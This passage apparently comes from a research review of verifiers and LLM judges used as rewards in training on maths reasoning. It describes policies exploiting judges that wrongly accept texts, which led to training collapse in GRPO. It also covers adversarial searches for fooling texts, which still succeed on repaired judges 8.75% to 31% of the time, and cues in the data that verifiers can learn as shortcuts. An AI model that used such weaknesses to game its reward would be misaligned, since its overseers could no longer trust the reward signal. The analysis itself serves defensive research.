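Such mistakes would bias training as well as add noise. When the generator writes a correct but unusual step that the program marks wrong and the verifier rightly accepts, the generator earns +1 and the verifier loses a point. These rewards train the generator to write more such steps and the verifier to reject them. In the worst case, the verifier replaces its old shortcuts with a new one, accepting steps because they resemble the reference solution. Juneja and colleagues' accuracy gains suggest that this effect did not dominate, but testing the verifier on correct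 solutions that use unusual methods would measure it directly.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related repair for judges that return yes or no. They searched for short texts that a judge wrongly accepts and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. They then used it as the reward in GRPO, so their test, unlike Master-RM's, included training. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. The large gap between the original mean and median shows that a few runs had produced most of the false positives. On two sets of problems, eight runs collapsed through false positives with the original judge, and none did with the fine-tuned judge.

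When the researchers repeated their search against the hardened judges, they found new texts that still worked between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The policies probably avoided collapse because they can only exploit texts they happen to write, while a deliberate search tries many that a policy would almost never produce. A different policy or a longer run might still produce one that works. The study used a single combination of policy and judge, so it does not show how often that would happen.

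### What added examples can teach by accident

Any feature that separates the added examples from the rest of the data can become a new cue. In Master-RM's training data, a small Qwen model wrote the original responses, which received both verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini wrote all the added responses, which received only NO. The added responses are also much shorter than a full solution. A checker could learn to reject responses in GPT-4o-mini's style, or short responses in general, because either would lower its training loss.

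The verifier's good results on VerifyBench make a severe problem unlikely. A more specific test would use complete solutions by GPT-4o-mini and correct single-number answers. Adding such responses to the training data, labeled YES, would also prevent the problem, because neither the writer nor the length would then predict the verdict.

Agrawal and colleagues warn that a verifier may exploit artefacts in synthetic errors. Partly for this reason, they use later steps of real solutions as the incorrect continuations. This keeps the writer and the style the same, but it makes position informative. In a six-step solution, the first step can never appear too early, while the sixth can appear in place of any of the five before it. In these pairs, text that sounds like an opening is therefore always on the correct side, and text that sounds like a conclusion tends to be on the wrong side.

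A verifier could lower its loss by scoring openings higher and conclusions lower. This could reinforce an existing flaw, since the original verifier already gave full reward to a policy that wrote only an opening sentence. The pairs with human labels discourage this bias, but they are a minority. Scoring the same opening sentence before and after PRISM's training would show whether the verifier learned it.

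Developers can look for such artefacts before training a verifier. One way is to train a simple classifier to predict the label from the added step alone, without the question or the earlier steps. If it does much better than chance, the text of the step contains clues to the label. A score near chance would not prove that the data is free of artefacts, because a larger model might find a subtler pattern.

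Over-rejection is a second side effect, and it grows with the length of a solution. Suppose that a verifier accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and that its errors are independent. With an FNR of 4.3% per step, it accepts 64% of correct ten-step solutions. With PRISM's FNR of 12.7%, it accepts 26%. Acceptance of solutions with one wrong step falls proportionally more, from 47% to 14%, so a larger share of the accepted solutions is correct. If half of all solutions are correct and the other half have one wrong step, that share rises from 58% to 65%, but the verifier rejects about three quarters of the correct ones.

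Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the verifier is used. Best-of-N can make up for some of the wrongly rejected solutions by drawing more samples, but in training, a policy that rarely solves a hard problem may receive no reward when it does. False negatives can also be systematic. A verifier that learns to reject premature conclusions may also reject the brief solutions of a strong model that skips routine algebra, and training would then push that model towards writing out every line. Corrections for length carry a similar risk. In CoLD, too large a length penalty lowered accuracy.

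### Cues that nobody thought to include

Most of these repairs require someone to know about the problem first. One failed training run led to Master-RM's additions, and mistakes that experts had noticed led to CompassVerifier's. If neither a person nor a search has found a cue, it stays linked to correctness in the training data, and the verifier can keep using it.

Robustness sometimes spreads beyond the added examples. Training on sentences also made Master-RM better at rejecting punctuation, and models trained on paraphrases handled other rewrites better. But the measured robustness depends on the test. Master-RM's FPR of 0.1% comes from ten fixed replies that Zhao and colleagues had chosen because they fooled other judges, so it measures whether known weaknesses have gone. The hardened judges' rates of 8.75% to 31% come from a new search against the repaired models, which measures how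 many other weaknesses remain. A new search against Master-RM could give a much higher figure than 0.1%, so these results do not show that Master-RM is the safer judge.

Leaving the question out of the prompt and filtering out empty replies require no training, but neither helps the verifier catch a faulty step in the middle of a fluent solution. The verifier has to get better at checking the reasoning to catch that kind of error. New training examples can help only if their labels are correct, and reliable labels are the scarcest part of the data on hard problems.
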